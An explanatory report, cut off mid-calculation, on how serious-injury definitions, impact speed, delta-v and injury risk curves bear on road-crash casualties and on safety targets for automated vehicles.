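# Speed and Driver Error as Causes of Serious Injury in Road Crashes, and What They Imply for Automated Vehicle Safety Targets

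## What counts as a serious injury, a cause and a safety target

Road crashes killed about 19,400 people in the European Union in 2025 and seriously injured roughly 100,000, according to FERSI's *New Publication from ERSO* (2026), a notice from a European association of road safety research institutes. The EU aims to halve both numbers by 2030. Deaths fell by 3% in 2025, well short of the pace needed to meet that target.

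Most accounts of crashes that cause serious injury begin with a driver's mistake, such as looking away, misjudging a gap or reacting late. If nearly every crash involves such a mistake, would preventing the mistakes prevent the serious injuries, or would speeds have to change too? This matters for automated vehicles, which may make fewer of these mistakes but still need distance to stop, and which hit a pedestrian at 50 km/h with the same force as any other car. The answer depends on what "serious", "speed" and "cause" mean, and each term is used in several ways in road safety statistics.

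### Serious injury

Hospitals and crash researchers grade injuries on the *Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS)*, which the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine (AAAM) publishes. A coder grades each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal) according to the body region and the damage. A person's highest grade is their maximum AIS, or MAIS, so MAIS3+ means that their worst injury is graded 3 (serious) or higher. A skull fracture, several broken ribs or a broken thigh bone can put someone in this group.

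AAAM's *General AIS FAQs* explains that the grade includes the threat to life, which is not the same as lasting harm. The European Commission's *Serious Injuries* (2018) points out that a lower-leg injury may threaten life very little yet take longer to heal, or cost more to treat, than an injury with a higher grade. Some neck injuries look minor at first and get worse later. MAIS3+ therefore leaves out some people whom a crash disables for years. The Commission and the member states nevertheless agreed on it as the common EU definition in January 2013 because it rests on a medical diagnosis rather than a police officer's impression.

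Until then, countries had used their own definitions, and many still publish their own figures alongside the common one. The usual test was a hospital stay of at least 24 hours, as in Germany, Spain, France and the Netherlands. Austria counted anyone whose health suffered for more than 24 days, and Hungary anyone who needed hospital care or more than eight days to heal.

Hospital admission is a much broader criterion than MAIS3+. In England between 1999 and 2011, only 15% of the motorcyclists and 9% of the cyclists admitted to hospital after a crash had MAIS3+ injuries, according to the Department for Transport's *Estimating clinically seriously injured (MAIS3+) road casualties in the UK*. In the Australian state of Victoria, the share was 18.2% among all hospitalised drivers who were clients of the state's injury insurer, according to *Achieving Vision Zero through the Safe System*, from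 the Monash University Accident Research Centre (MUARC). It was 47% among the 400 hospitalised drivers whose crashes MUARC investigated, so that study over-represents severe injuries.

In the United States the official count comes from the police. Officers rate each person on the KABCO scale: K for killed, A for suspected serious injury, B for suspected minor injury, C for possible injury and O for no apparent injury. FHWA's *The National Definition For Serious Injuries MMUCC 4th Edition*, from the US highway administration, lists seven things that make an injury an "A":

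- a severe cut that exposes tissue or causes heavy blood loss
- a broken or distorted arm or leg
- a crush injury
- a suspected skull, chest or abdominal injury beyond bruises and minor cuts
- significant burns
- unconsciousness on leaving the scene
- paralysis

Burdett, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Accuracy of "Serious Injury" Reporting*, matched Wisconsin police reports with hospital records for 2017, the first year in which the state used this definition. They found that 62.5% of the people rated "A" had a MAIS of only 1 or 2. They treat this as overestimation by the officers, but part of the mismatch must come from the definition, since a plain broken arm meets the test for "A" and is usually graded below 3.

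*KABCO-to-MAIS Translators* (Wang, 2023), the US road safety agency's set of tables for converting one scale to the other, gives national figures close to Wisconsin's. About 33% of people coded "A" turn out to have MAIS3+ or fatal injuries, and 6% have no injury. Officers also miss serious injuries, many of them internal. In Wang's counts of vehicle occupants for 2017 to 2019, fewer than half of the survivors with MAIS3+ injuries had an "A" on the police form, and most of the others had a "B" or a "C".

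These errors can cancel out in the totals, which makes them easy to overlook. In the Carolina Center for Health Informatics' *Law Enforcement-Based Injury Severity Rating for Injured Pedestrians* (2019), police rated 14% of 664 injured pedestrians in North Carolina as killed or seriously injured, and hospital codes put 12% at MAIS3+. But only 46% of the pedestrians rated "A" had been admitted to hospital or died, and 13% of those rated "B" had too.

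Britain publishes a combined total of people killed or seriously injured (KSI). The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* counts an injury as serious if the person stays in hospital as an in-patient. Fractures, concussion, internal injuries and severe cuts count even without a hospital stay. The transport research company TRL (2026) reports 1,538 deaths and 29,918 people killed or seriously injured in 2025. Serious injuries therefore make up about 95% of the total, so any change in how the police record them affects it. The Department for Transport's *Guide to severity adjustments for reported road casualties Great Britain* reports that when many forces switched to software that derives severity from a list of injuries, the change alone added between 5 and 15% to the national count of serious injuries.

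The British figures give roughly 18 serious injuries for every death. Peter Whitten, in slides on the European Transport Safety Council's website, gives an EU average of five per death by MAIS3+ and eight by police data, with Germany, Austria and the Netherlands near 20. Most of the gap comes from differences in how serious injury is defined, so these ratios don't show that British or German crashes seriously injure four times as many people per death as crashes in the rest of Europe.

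The same mistake can distort comparisons between automated vehicles and human drivers. Wang's counts for 2017 to 2019 include about 424,000 people whom police rated "A" and about 274,000 survivors with MAIS3+ injuries, all from the same set of crashes. Suppose a company counted MAIS3+ injuries in its vehicles' crashes and compared the rate with a human benchmark (the crash or injury rate of human drivers) based on police "A" ratings. Its vehicles would appear about a third safer than human drivers even if they were equally dangerous.

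Under-reporting has the opposite effect. The Department for Transport's *Linking police and health data on road collisions* (2025) searched police data for 762 patients of specialist ambulance teams in south-west England whose crashes the police should have recorded. It found 48% of them, and 5% of the cyclists who crashed without another vehicle. The sample is small and regional, and the matching missed some people. Even so, a human benchmark based on police records alone is probably too low, which would make an automated fleet with complete records look worse than it is.

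The obvious remedy is to use MAIS3+ everywhere, and the National Academies' *Near-Term Solutions to Measuring Serious Injury* recommended it for the United States. But MAIS3+ requires hospital or trauma records, which most states were slow to link to crash reports.

### Four speeds in one crash

In an ordinary rear-end crash, a car travelling at 60 km/h on a main road might come up behind a car of the same weight that has slowed to 20 km/h to turn off. The driver behind looks up late, brakes, and hits the slower car at 50 km/h.

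The *travel speed* of the rear car, its speed before the driver reacts, is 60 km/h. Its *impact speed*, at the moment of contact, is 50 km/h. The *closing speed*, at which the two cars approach each other, is only 30 km/h, because the front car is moving away at 20. If the cars crumple together and carry on as one, they share a speed of 35 km/h, so the rear car has lost 15 km/h and the front car has gained 15. This change in velocity during the collision is the *delta-v*. For two vehicles in line that do not bounce apart,

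delta-v of car 1 = closing speed × mass of car 2 ÷ (mass of car 1 + mass of car 2)

If the rear car weighed 2,000 kg and the front car 1,000 kg, the rear car's delta-v would be 10 km/h and the front car's 20 km/h.

If the driver had swerved and hit a tree at the same 50 km/h, the closing speed would have been 50 km/h and the delta-v about the same, more than three times the delta-v in the rear-end crash. If the car had hit a pedestrian, its delta-v would have been close to zero, even though the pedestrian could have been seriously injured. Researchers therefore mostly use delta-v for people inside vehicles and impact speed for people outside them.

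Much of the modern evidence comes from the event data recorder, a device in the car that stores speed and braking for the seconds before a crash. Many recorders also store the delta-v. An investigator can read the travel speed from these data and estimate the impact speed. The closing speed is harder to determine because the recorder does not store the other party's speed.

Travel speed and impact speed are often closer than drivers imagine. Of the crashes that MUARC investigated, 45.5% showed no braking before impact. Where drivers did brake, they had 1.3 seconds on average to do so and reduced their speed by less than a third.

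### Distance, crashes and injuries

One formula connects all this to the number of people hurt:

**expected serious injuries = distance driven × crashes per unit of distance × probability of serious injury per crash**

Road safety researchers call the three terms exposure, risk and consequence. Göran Nilsson's thesis *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model* and Connected Automated Driving's *Traffic safety*, part of a European guide to evaluating automated driving, both use these three dimensions. Strictly, the last term should be the average number of seriously injured people per crash, because one crash can injure several. On rural roads in New Zealand, head-on collisions account for 19% of severe crashes but 25% of the people killed or seriously injured, according to *Reassessing Crash Causation Factors and Crash Types*, part of the World Road Association (PIARC) safety manual.

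Suppose a fleet drives 100 million km and has two crashes per million km, and one crash in a hundred causes a serious injury. The fleet would have 200 crashes and an expected two serious injuries. Halving the crash rate, with the same mix of crashes, would reduce the expected injuries to one, as would halving the probability of injury in a crash. Doing both would reduce them to 0.5.

Driver error mainly affects the crash rate. A driver who misjudges a gap or misses a red light can cause a collision, but the mistake does not by itself determine how hard the impact is. It has some influence, because a driver who never sees the danger does not brake. Speed affects both the crash rate and the force of impact. A faster car travels farther before its driver reacts and needs more road to stop, so more mistakes end in a crash, and the impacts are harder.

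A target based on crash counts can mislead because the crash rate and the probability of injury per crash are not independent. Suppose the fleet avoids 100 of its 200 crashes, but those 100 are all bumps in car parks that would have hurt nobody. Crashes fall by half while serious injuries stay at two, so the probability of serious injury per crash doubles from 1% to 2%.

### What "cause" can mean

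An injury in a road crash can have several possible causes. PIARC describes a 20-year-old man driving to an important appointment in the rain on worn tyres. He enters a bend that is tighter than the design standard allows, oversteers, drifts onto a gravel shoulder and hits a tree.

In the strictest sense, a cause is a condition without which the crash would not have happened. The rain, the tyres, the bend and the steering may all be causes here. The tree is a condition of the injury but not of the loss of control, because without it the driver would still have left the road, perhaps with only a dented car. Speed can be a condition of the loss of control, the injury or both.

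Investigators can rarely prove what would have happened otherwise, so they usually record *contributing factors*, which are those that in their judgement helped to bring about the crash or its injuries. One crash can have several. MUARC lists driver error as a contributing factor in 59.5% of its crashes, and in 72.4% of those at sites that combined a high speed limit with a poor road layout. PIARC cites a warning by the researcher Kimber that "driver behaviour" is a broad category, easy to fill in by default when the evidence is incomplete.

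US crash surveys also assign a *critical reason*, the immediate reason for the last event before the crash. Each crash gets only one, so the shares add up to 100%. The often quoted 94% for drivers is the share of crashes in which the critical reason was assigned to the driver. It does not mean that drivers were the sole cause or at fault. In PIARC's example, the critical reason would probably be the young man's steering, and the main tally would not include the bend or the tyres.

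The *attributable fraction* is the share of crashes or injuries that would disappear if one factor went away and everything else stayed the same. It is the number a policymaker needs, and it can be far smaller than the share of crashes in which the factor was present. Exceeding the speed limit was a contributing factor in 26.2% of MUARC's crashes, yet MUARC estimates that full compliance with existing limits would prevent only 7.9% of hospitalisation crashes. A standard formula helps to explain the gap:

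attributable fraction = share of crashes with the factor × (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

MUARC estimates that driving 5 km/h over the limit multiplies the risk of such a crash by 1.44, so 100 of every 144 crashes among drivers at that speed would have happened anyway. If all the speeding drivers had been 5 km/h over, the formula would give 26.2% × 0.44 ÷ 1.44, or about 8%. Their speeds varied, so the close match with 7.9% is partly luck, but the reasoning holds. The calculation covers only speed above the limit, and lowering the limit is a separate change with its own attributable fraction.

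Shares for several causes can add up to more than 100% because one injury can require more than one cause. Imagine 100 serious-injury crashes. In 40 of them the injury required both a mistake and a high speed, in 30 only a mistake, in 20 only a high speed, and in 10 neither. Removing the mistakes would prevent 70 injuries, and removing the high speeds would prevent 60. These shares add up to 130% because the 40 shared cases count twice, but removing both causes would prevent only 90 injuries. Driver error and speed can therefore both have large shares.

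### Automated vehicles and safety targets

In this report, an automated vehicle is one whose automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions, with no human supervising. These *operating conditions* are the roads, speeds, weather and places the developer designed the system for, such as city streets with limits up to 70 km/h, in daylight or darkness but not in snow. A fair human benchmark has to come from similar roads and conditions. The *acceptance criterion* is the stated level of risk or performance that the vehicle must meet before anyone may use it. It might set a maximum number of crashes or MAIS3+ injuries per million kilometres. Vision Zero, the policy of designing roads so that nobody dies or suffers a serious injury on them, has a long-term target of zero such injuries. A crash limit constrains only how often the vehicle hits something, while an injury limit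 also constrains how hard it may hit, and so how fast it may drive where a collision remains possible.

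## How impact speed determines injury

The kinetic energy of a moving car is half its mass times the square of its speed:

E = ½ × m × v²

A car has 2.8 times as much kinetic energy at 50 km/h as at 30 km/h. In a collision, most of this energy goes into bending metal, and some can go into the people inside the car or in front of it.

Yet a driver who brakes to a halt from 50 km/h gets rid of as much energy as one who hits a wall at that speed, and comes to no harm. The difference is the distance over which the body stops. If the deceleration a is steady over a distance d,

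a = v² ÷ (2 × d)

Hard braking, at roughly 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity (0.8 g), stops a car from 50 km/h in about 12 metres. Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, modelled a small saloon whose front could crumple by 0.59 metres before the passenger compartment began to give way. Stopping from 50 km/h in that distance takes an average of nearly 17 g. Belted occupants slow down with the car over slightly more than that distance. Unbelted occupants keep moving at 50 km/h until they hit the dashboard or windscreen and stop within centimetres, at a far higher deceleration. Pedestrians are cushioned only by whatever give there is in the bonnet and the glass.

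### Delta-v and the lighter car

Collisions between cars mostly last about a tenth of a second, so the change in velocity is a good guide to how violently the occupants decelerate. It follows from the conservation of momentum. While two cars are in contact they push on each other with equal and opposite forces, which leaves their total momentum unchanged. If they crumple together and move off at a common velocity u, then

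m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ = (m₁ + m₂) × u

Solving for u and subtracting it from each car's velocity before the crash gives the earlier formula, in which delta-v equals the closing speed times the other car's share of the total mass.

Suppose a 1,500 kg car and a 2,500 kg car collide head-on at 50 km/h each. Taking the lighter car's direction as positive, their shared velocity after impact is u = (1,500 × 50 − 2,500 × 50) ÷ 4,000 = −12.5 km/h, so the heavier car pushes the lighter one backwards. The lighter car goes from +50 to −12.5, a delta-v of 62.5 km/h, and the heavier car from −50 to −12.5, a delta-v of 37.5 km/h. Both drivers had the same impact speed, but the lighter car's delta-v was two-thirds larger.

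Death rates show the same imbalance. Wieberneit, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025), in *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks*, quote figures from one dataset for the heaviest 1% of vehicles, at about 3,100 kg, and the lightest 1%, at about 1,040 kg. Among the vehicles' own occupants, there were 4.1 deaths per 10,000 crashes for the heaviest and 15.8 for the lightest. In the cars they collided with, there were 37 for the heaviest and 2.6 for the lightest.

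For cars that meet at an angle φ, Jurewicz, Sobhani and colleagues (2015), in *Proposed vehicle impact speed*, use the same mass ratio with a closing speed of

√(v₁² + v₂² − 2 × v₁ × v₂ × cos φ)

Two cars of equal mass, each travelling at 50 km/h, have a delta-v of 50 km/h if they collide head-on (φ = 180°) and about 35 km/h if they collide at a right angle. The formula leaves out rebound, rotation, vehicle stiffness and where each car is hit, so the delta-v in an actual crash can differ considerably from the calculated value.

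Injury risk depends on the direction of impact as well as delta-v, so a lower delta-v does not make the right-angle crash safer for everyone. Jurewicz and colleagues reproduce curves that Bahouth and others fitted to US crashes of cars built after 2002. At the same delta-v, front-seat occupants were at highest risk in impacts on their own side of the car, followed by far-side, frontal and rear impacts. A door is thin and has less room to crumple than the engine bay or the boot.

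### Injury risk curves

Two people can go through the same delta-v and come out with different injuries, since they differ in age, build, posture and luck. Researchers therefore estimate a probability of injury at each speed, and most of them use a logistic curve:

P(v) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × v))

Here P is the probability of an injury of a stated severity, and v is the impact speed or delta-v in km/h. Researchers estimate a and b from crash data. The odds of injury are P ÷ (1 − P), and their natural logarithm is a + b × v. Each extra km/h multiplies the odds by e^b, so b sets how steeply the risk rises. Changing a shifts the whole curve along the speed axis, and the risk reaches 50% at v = −a ÷ b.

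One such curve comes from Campolettano, Scanlon and Victor, researchers at Waymo, which runs automated taxis. *Representative Pedestrian Collision Injury Risk Distributions for a Dense-Urban US ODD* adapts a German pedestrian curve to the ages of pedestrians hit by vehicles in the United States. For injuries of AIS 3 or higher, a is −4.257 and b is 0.073, which gives a risk of 6% at 20 km/h, 11% at 30, 21% at 40, 35% at 50 and 53% at 60. The odds roughly double with each additional 10 km/h.

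To fit a curve, a researcher needs the speed and outcome of each crash in a sample. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025), a study of emergency braking aided by radio signals, codes each outcome as 1 for a severe or fatal injury and 0 for a slight one. It then finds a and b by maximum likelihood. For any trial values of a and b, the curve gives each person in the sample a probability P of severe injury. The likelihood is the product of P for everyone with a severe injury and 1 − P for everyone without one. A computer searches for the values of a and b that maximize this product, and so make the observed outcomes most probable. If the sample over-represents some kinds of crash, the researcher can weight the cases, so that one representing fifty similar crashes counts fifty times.

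Estimating the injury risk in a crash between two cars requires two risk curves, one for each car's delta-v. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) combines them by assuming that, at given delta-vs, an injury in one car does not make an injury in the other more likely. If the probabilities of injury in the two cars are P₁ and P₂, the probability of at least one injury is then 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂). With a risk of 10% in the lighter car and 2% in the heavier one, the risk for the crash is 11.8%.

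### People in cars

*Impact speed and the risk of serious injury in vehicle crashes* (Doecke, Baldock and colleagues, 2020) estimates the risk of serious injury at different impact speeds, with a separate logistic curve for each of four kinds of impact. The data cover 1,274 vehicles from a US crash survey for 2011 to 2015, all with a known injury outcome and an impact speed from an event data recorder. The risk of serious injury reached 1% at 28 km/h in head-on impacts, 51 km/h in side impacts, 64 km/h in other frontal impacts and 67 km/h in rear impacts.

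Much of the gap between 28 and 64 km/h comes from the speed of the other vehicle. When two cars of equal weight meet head-on at 28 km/h each, both have a delta-v of 28 km/h. A car travelling at 64 km/h that hits a stationary car of the same weight has a delta-v of 32 km/h, which is nearly the same.

The order changes at higher risks. *Injury risk curves to guide safe speed limits on Swedish roads* (Lubbe, Jeppsson and colleagues, 2024) gives the speeds at which Doecke's curves reach 10% risk: 53 km/h for head-on impacts, 71 for side, 88 for rear and 108 for other frontal impacts. The risk rises from 1% to 10% with an increase of 20 km/h in a side impact, compared with 44 km/h in a frontal impact that isn't head-on. Going slightly too fast at a junction therefore adds more risk than the 1% figures alone suggest.

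Waymo researchers have since estimated 10% thresholds for a wider range of road users. In *TARGET setting for high severity collisions*, Campolettano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used existing injury models to find the speed at which the risk of MAIS3+ injury reached 10%. For people outside cars, they used models based on German crashes and put the threshold at 34 km/h for pedestrians and 49 km/h for cyclists and motorcyclists. For people in cars, they used US crashes and put the threshold, measured as closing speed, at 99 km/h in a frontal collision, 73 km/h in a near-side collision and 126 km/h in a rear-end collision. Older occupants and some seating positions had lower thresholds. Whether a 10% risk is tolerable is a separate question for the standards that use these curves.

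If both cars are travelling at the same speed, a closing speed of 99 km/h is 49.5 km/h per car, close to Doecke's 53 km/h. The comparison is reasonable because Doecke and colleagues defined head-on speed as half the closing speed, and both figures use US crashes and the same grade of injury. But Doecke's curves give the risk per vehicle, which rises with the number of occupants because any of them could be seriously injured. The TARGET thresholds depend on a person's age and seat, which suggests a risk per occupant. "Frontal" is also broader than "head-on", since a car that drives into the side of another also has a frontal impact.

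Keeping to either figure would not protect the occupants of a light car in a collision with a heavy one. In the example of the 1,500 kg and 2,500 kg cars, the closing speed was 100 km/h, almost exactly the TARGET threshold. Two cars of equal mass would each have had a delta-v of 50 km/h, but the lighter car's was 62.5 km/h, so the risk to its occupants was probably well above 10%.

Other estimates for head-on crashes are further apart. A 2022 analysis of German crashes by Lubbe, Wu and Jeppsson, cited by Lubbe and colleagues, estimated that drivers reach the 10% risk at a closing speed of 112 km/h, or 56 km/h per car. Lubbe and colleagues' own study, also German, puts it at 75 km/h, and Jurewicz and colleagues put it at only 30 km/h.

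| Source | Crash data | Head-on speed per car at 10% MAIS3+ risk | How the speed is defined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurewicz and colleagues | US | 30 km/h | Converted from delta-v, for equal cars |
| Campolettano and colleagues | US | 49.5 km/h | Half the closing speed |
| Doecke and colleagues | US | 53 km/h | Half the closing speed |
| Lubbe, Wu and Jeppsson | German | 56 km/h | Half the closing speed |
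| Lubbe and colleagues | German, with estimated damage-only crashes added | 75 km/h | Each car's own impact speed |

Part of the spread arises because the studies define speed differently. A car that crashes at 75 km/h may have hit an oncoming car travelling at 40 km/h, in which case half the closing speed is only 57.5 km/h. But for two cars of equal mass, half the closing speed is the delta-v, so the gap between Jurewicz's 30 km/h and Doecke's 53 km/h must come from differences in the crashes studied and the statistical models used. Jurewicz and colleagues call their values indicative, and 30 km/h looks too low because three estimates agree fairly closely, at between 49.5 and 56 km/h.

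The evidence is more consistent for side impacts. Doecke's figure is 71 km/h, TARGET's is a closing speed of 73 km/h, and Lubbe and colleagues found 70 km/h for near-side crashes. The rear-end figures are 88 and 126 km/h, but the first is an impact speed and the second is a closing speed, and these differ when the car in front is moving.

### Pedestrians

Estimates of a pedestrian's risk of death at an impact speed of about 50 km/h differ widely. EFA's *Speed and Speeding* (2026), from a European association of driving schools, puts the risk at 10% at 30 km/h and 80% at 50 km/h. *Urban Speed Limits Should Be Set at 50 Kmh or Less*, from the Global Road Safety Partnership, puts the risk for an adult below 20% at speeds under 50 km/h and at almost 60% at 80 km/h.

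The pessimistic figures are old. The European Commission traces one survival curve to a 1979 study by Ashton and Mackay. Wramborg published another set of figures in 2005, which road agencies in Australia and New Zealand adopted. It put the risk of death at 10% for pedestrians hit at 30 km/h, side impacts at 50 km/h and head-on collisions at 70 km/h. Jurewicz and colleagues looked for the origin of these figures and found that Wramborg had given no source, and that a 1999 paper with the same thresholds cited only policy documents and speeches.

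Early samples overstated the risk of death because investigators were more likely to hear of a crash if someone had died. Suppose cars hit 1,000 pedestrians at 50 km/h and 70 of them die, a risk of 7%. If a research team records all 70 deaths but only one in ten of the 930 survivors, its sample has 163 people, 43% of whom died. The team cannot detect this error from the sample alone. It can correct the error only by using a fuller count to find how many survivors are missing, then giving each recorded survivor a weight of ten.

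*Real-world car-to-pedestrian-crash data from an urban centre* (Schmucker, Beirau and colleagues, 2010) shows how easily a sample can overrepresent severe crashes. The research teams attended 160 pedestrian crashes in Berlin but could use only 37, mainly because the police had cleared the scene before the engineers finished. They also excluded impacts below 20 km/h. The remaining crashes had a mean speed of 49.5 km/h, and 24% of the pedestrians died. The sample was adequate for the study's purpose of comparing real injuries with laboratory tests, but a risk curve fitted to it without weights would have been far too high.

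Rosén and Sander made the best-known correction in 2009, using the German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS), whose teams drive to crash sites around Dresden and Hanover and reconstruct what happened. According to *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019), the data covered 2,127 pedestrians in crashes between 1999 and 2007. Rosén and Sander found much lower risks of death than earlier studies had, and they attributed the difference mainly to the excess of severe cases in the older samples. Later German work produced similar results, with a 10% risk of death at about 56 km/h. In the United States, *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (Tefft, 2013) reweighted crashes from 1994 to 1998 to correct for the same excess.

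These corrections lowered the estimated risk of death, but the risk still rises steeply with impact speed. The formula that Campolettano, Scanlon and Victor derived from German data gives a fatality risk of 1.2% at 30 km/h, 2.9% at 40 and 6.6% at 50, so a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h is more than five times as likely to die as one hit at 30.

Serious injuries also start to occur at much lower speeds than deaths. At 50 km/h, the same authors' formulas give a 35% risk of an injury of AIS 3 or higher, five times the risk of death. A speed limit or vehicle target that seems acceptable based on deaths alone may therefore still allow many serious injuries. Slow impacts also cause many serious injuries because they are so common. Pickering and Burnham cite 1980 British data in which about a third of severe pedestrian injuries happened below 30 km/h.

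Estimates of the 10% point for serious injury to pedestrians range from 20 to 34 km/h. The lowest comes from Jurewicz and colleagues, who relied on a curve that Davis published in 2001. Autoliv, a maker of airbags and seat belts whose researchers wrote the 2022 German analysis, puts it at 25 km/h. Waymo's version of the German curve, which uses US ages, puts it at 28 km/h, and TARGET's newer model, also based on German crashes, puts it at 34 km/h. Autoliv's figure for cyclists and motorcyclists, 20 to 25 km/h, is a speed limit for both parties. If a car and a cyclist each travel at that speed and meet head-on, they close at 40 to 50 km/h, which is consistent with TARGET's figure of 49 km/h.

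### Age, vehicle height and front shape

In recent US crashes, the risk to pedestrians reached 10% at a slightly lower speed than in any of these German estimates. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 frontal crashes for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Most were in Michigan between 2015 and 2022. Severe cases were overrepresented, so the researchers weighted the sample to match the mix of injuries in national data. The risk of serious or fatal injury reached 10% at 24 km/h and 50% at 49 km/h.

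Monfort and Mueller's model includes the height of the bonnet's leading edge, where the vehicle's front meets the bonnet. In their sample the median height was 75 cm for cars and 109 cm for pickup trucks. At 24 km/h, height made little difference to the risk, which was 9.4% at the median car height and 10.8% at the median pickup height. At 56 km/h the risks were 51.8% and 90.5%. When they set the height to that of a car, their curve roughly matched the German one, so taller vehicles may explain most of the difference between the two countries. If so, a German curve would be a poor guide to a pedestrian's risk from a tall vehicle at 50 km/h, but a fair one at 25 km/h.

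The mechanism is plausible. A low car hits the legs, and the pedestrian rolls onto the bonnet. A high front hits the torso or hip above the body's centre of gravity and tends to throw the person forward, where the vehicle may run them over. But the sample contained only 18 pickups, and the finding that height matters more at higher speeds was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), so the 90.5% figure is at best a rough estimate.

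*Association between passenger-vehicle front-end profiles and pedestrian injury severity* (Hu, Monfort and Cicchino, 2024) supports the general point with a much larger sample. It matched measurements of the fronts of 2,958 vehicle models, taken from photographs, with 17,897 police-reported pedestrian crashes in seven states. When the study came out, AgriNews (2023) reported that vehicles with bonnets higher than 40 inches (102 cm) were about 45% more likely to kill the pedestrian than vehicles with a sloping front and a bonnet no higher than 30 inches (76 cm). Between those heights, a blunt front was more dangerous than a sloping one. The study used police reports rather than reconstructed crashes, so its statistical evidence is stronger than its evidence on how the injuries happened.

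Age matters at least as much as the vehicle. In Monfort and Mueller's formula, each extra year of age raises the odds of serious injury by about 3%. If a car of median height hits a pedestrian at 40 km/h, the formula gives a risk of about 26% at age 42 and 47% at age 75. Car occupants show a similar pattern. Lubbe and colleagues cite a US study by Dean and others in which the risk of at least a moderate injury (MAIS2+) in head-on crashes reached 50% at 62 km/h for occupants over 65 and at 82 km/h for younger occupants. A single speed threshold for all pedestrians or all occupants therefore applies to someone in middle age, and older people face a higher risk at that speed.

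### Missing crashes and thin data

Oversampling of severe crashes is easier to correct than the complete absence of minor ones. GIDAS teams attend a crash only if someone reports an injury, and the US surveys behind the occupant curves include a crash only if at least one vehicle is towed. In *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes*, Morando (2025) estimated that the current US survey misses about 77% of the vehicles in rear-end crashes without injury. Morando assumed that low-speed crashes are the most common and that the chance of a report rises with delta-v, then fitted both assumptions to the recorded cases. The estimate depends heavily on the shapes assumed for these two relationships, and Morando advises caution until someone can check it against other data.

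Even at an impact speed of zero, the Waymo pedestrian formula gives a 1.4% risk of serious injury, and the matching formula for injuries of AIS 2 or higher gives 14%. Campolettano, Scanlon and Victor applied both formulas to 42 collisions that dashboard cameras had recorded in Los Angeles over about 106 million km of driving. More than half were below 16 km/h. The formulas predicted about three serious injuries and 14 of at least moderate severity. If all 42 collisions had been at zero speed, the formulas would still have predicted about 0.6 and 6, respectively. Some low-speed risk is real, because even a slow car can knock someone over and a fall can break a hip. But if an operator used these formulas to predict injuries for a fleet whose collisions were mostly slow, the fleet would look more dangerous than it was.

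Lubbe and colleagues tried to correct for the missing crashes in injury risk curves for car occupants. Using GIDAS data on 2,235 belted front-seat occupants of well-rated cars, they estimated the number of missing slower damage-only crashes from the faster ones, then refitted the curves with the estimated cases included. The speed at a 10% risk of MAIS3+ injury fell from 120 to 75 km/h in head-on crashes and from 140 to 70 km/h in near-side crashes.

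Adding uninjured people surprisingly makes high speeds look more dangerous, because this kind of curve has a single slope. When nearly everyone in the sample has some injury, even at 10 km/h, the best-fitting curve is flat and stays low at high speeds. Adding uninjured people at low speeds lowers that end of the curve, which makes the curve steeper and raises the upper end. Yet those extra cases contain no information about what happens to a person at 100 km/h. The new figures are more believable than the old ones, and the near-side curve closely matches Doecke's side-impact curve from US data. But the size of the change shows how much the risk estimates at high speeds depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

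Lubbe and colleagues also had few serious injuries to study. Only 34 occupants had MAIS3+ injuries in head-on crashes, 12 in near-side crashes and 7 in far-side crashes. The 95% interval is 65 to 90 km/h for the head-on figure of 75 km/h, and 55 to 100 km/h for the fixed-object figure of 70 km/h.

Errors in the speed estimates add to the uncertainty. Doecke and colleagues had recorder data, but most pedestrian studies rely on reconstruction. For the Michigan crashes in Monfort and Mueller's sample, a panel of experts estimated the speed from evidence at the scene and simulation software. Investigators elsewhere often calculate it from how far the car threw the pedestrian. Random errors mix slow crashes with fast ones. This flattens the fitted curve, which then overstates the risk at low speeds and understates it at high speeds.

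A risk curve also depends on the vehicles in its sample. GIDAS samples that start in 1999 include many cars with weaker structures and fewer airbags than current ones, so their curves would overstate the risk to occupants today. The US fleet, however, has shifted toward vehicles that are more dangerous to pedestrians. Monfort and Mueller report that SUVs grew from 30% of registered passenger vehicles in 2010 to 57% in 2023. They expected pedestrians to face a higher risk than in Tefft's data from the 1990s, but their curve reaches a 10% risk of death at 50 km/h, compared with 39 km/h in Tefft's. They suggest that Tefft's sample may have contained more pickups and vans.

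The speeds for 1% risk are the least certain. In a logistic curve, the gap between the speeds for 1% and 10% risk is always 2.4 ÷ b, where b is the curve's slope coefficient, whatever happened in the slowest crashes. Doecke's figure of 28 km/h for head-on impacts therefore depends as much on the slope of the curve at higher speeds as on any serious injuries near 28 km/h. Lubbe and colleagues reported 10% risks partly because the tails of such curves are less reliable, but they add that a policy aiming at zero serious injuries needs a risk limit much closer to zero.

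## How travel speed affects the chance and force of a crash

The injury risk curves are based on the speed at contact, but a driver chooses a travel speed. How much the car slows before contact depends on how soon the driver reacts and how much road remains for braking.

### Stopping distance

A car keeps its travel speed v during the driver's reaction time t, so it covers a distance of v × t before it starts to slow. Rearranging the earlier formula for a steady deceleration a gives the braking distance, v² ÷ (2 × a), whatever the car's mass. Together,

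**stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)**

with v in metres per second. Doubling the travel speed doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

A driver who takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road, needs 27.7 metres to stop from 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). The car travels 13.9 metres before it starts to slow and 13.8 metres while braking. At 60 km/h the two distances are 16.7 and 19.8 metres, or 36.5 metres in all.

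Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 27.7 metres ahead. The car travelling at 50 km/h just stops in time. The driver travelling at 60 km/h has only 11 metres left when the brakes come on. Braking over a distance x takes 2 × a × x off the square of the speed, so

impact speed = √(v² − 2 × a × x) = √(16.7² − 2 × 7 × 11) ≈ 11.1 m/s

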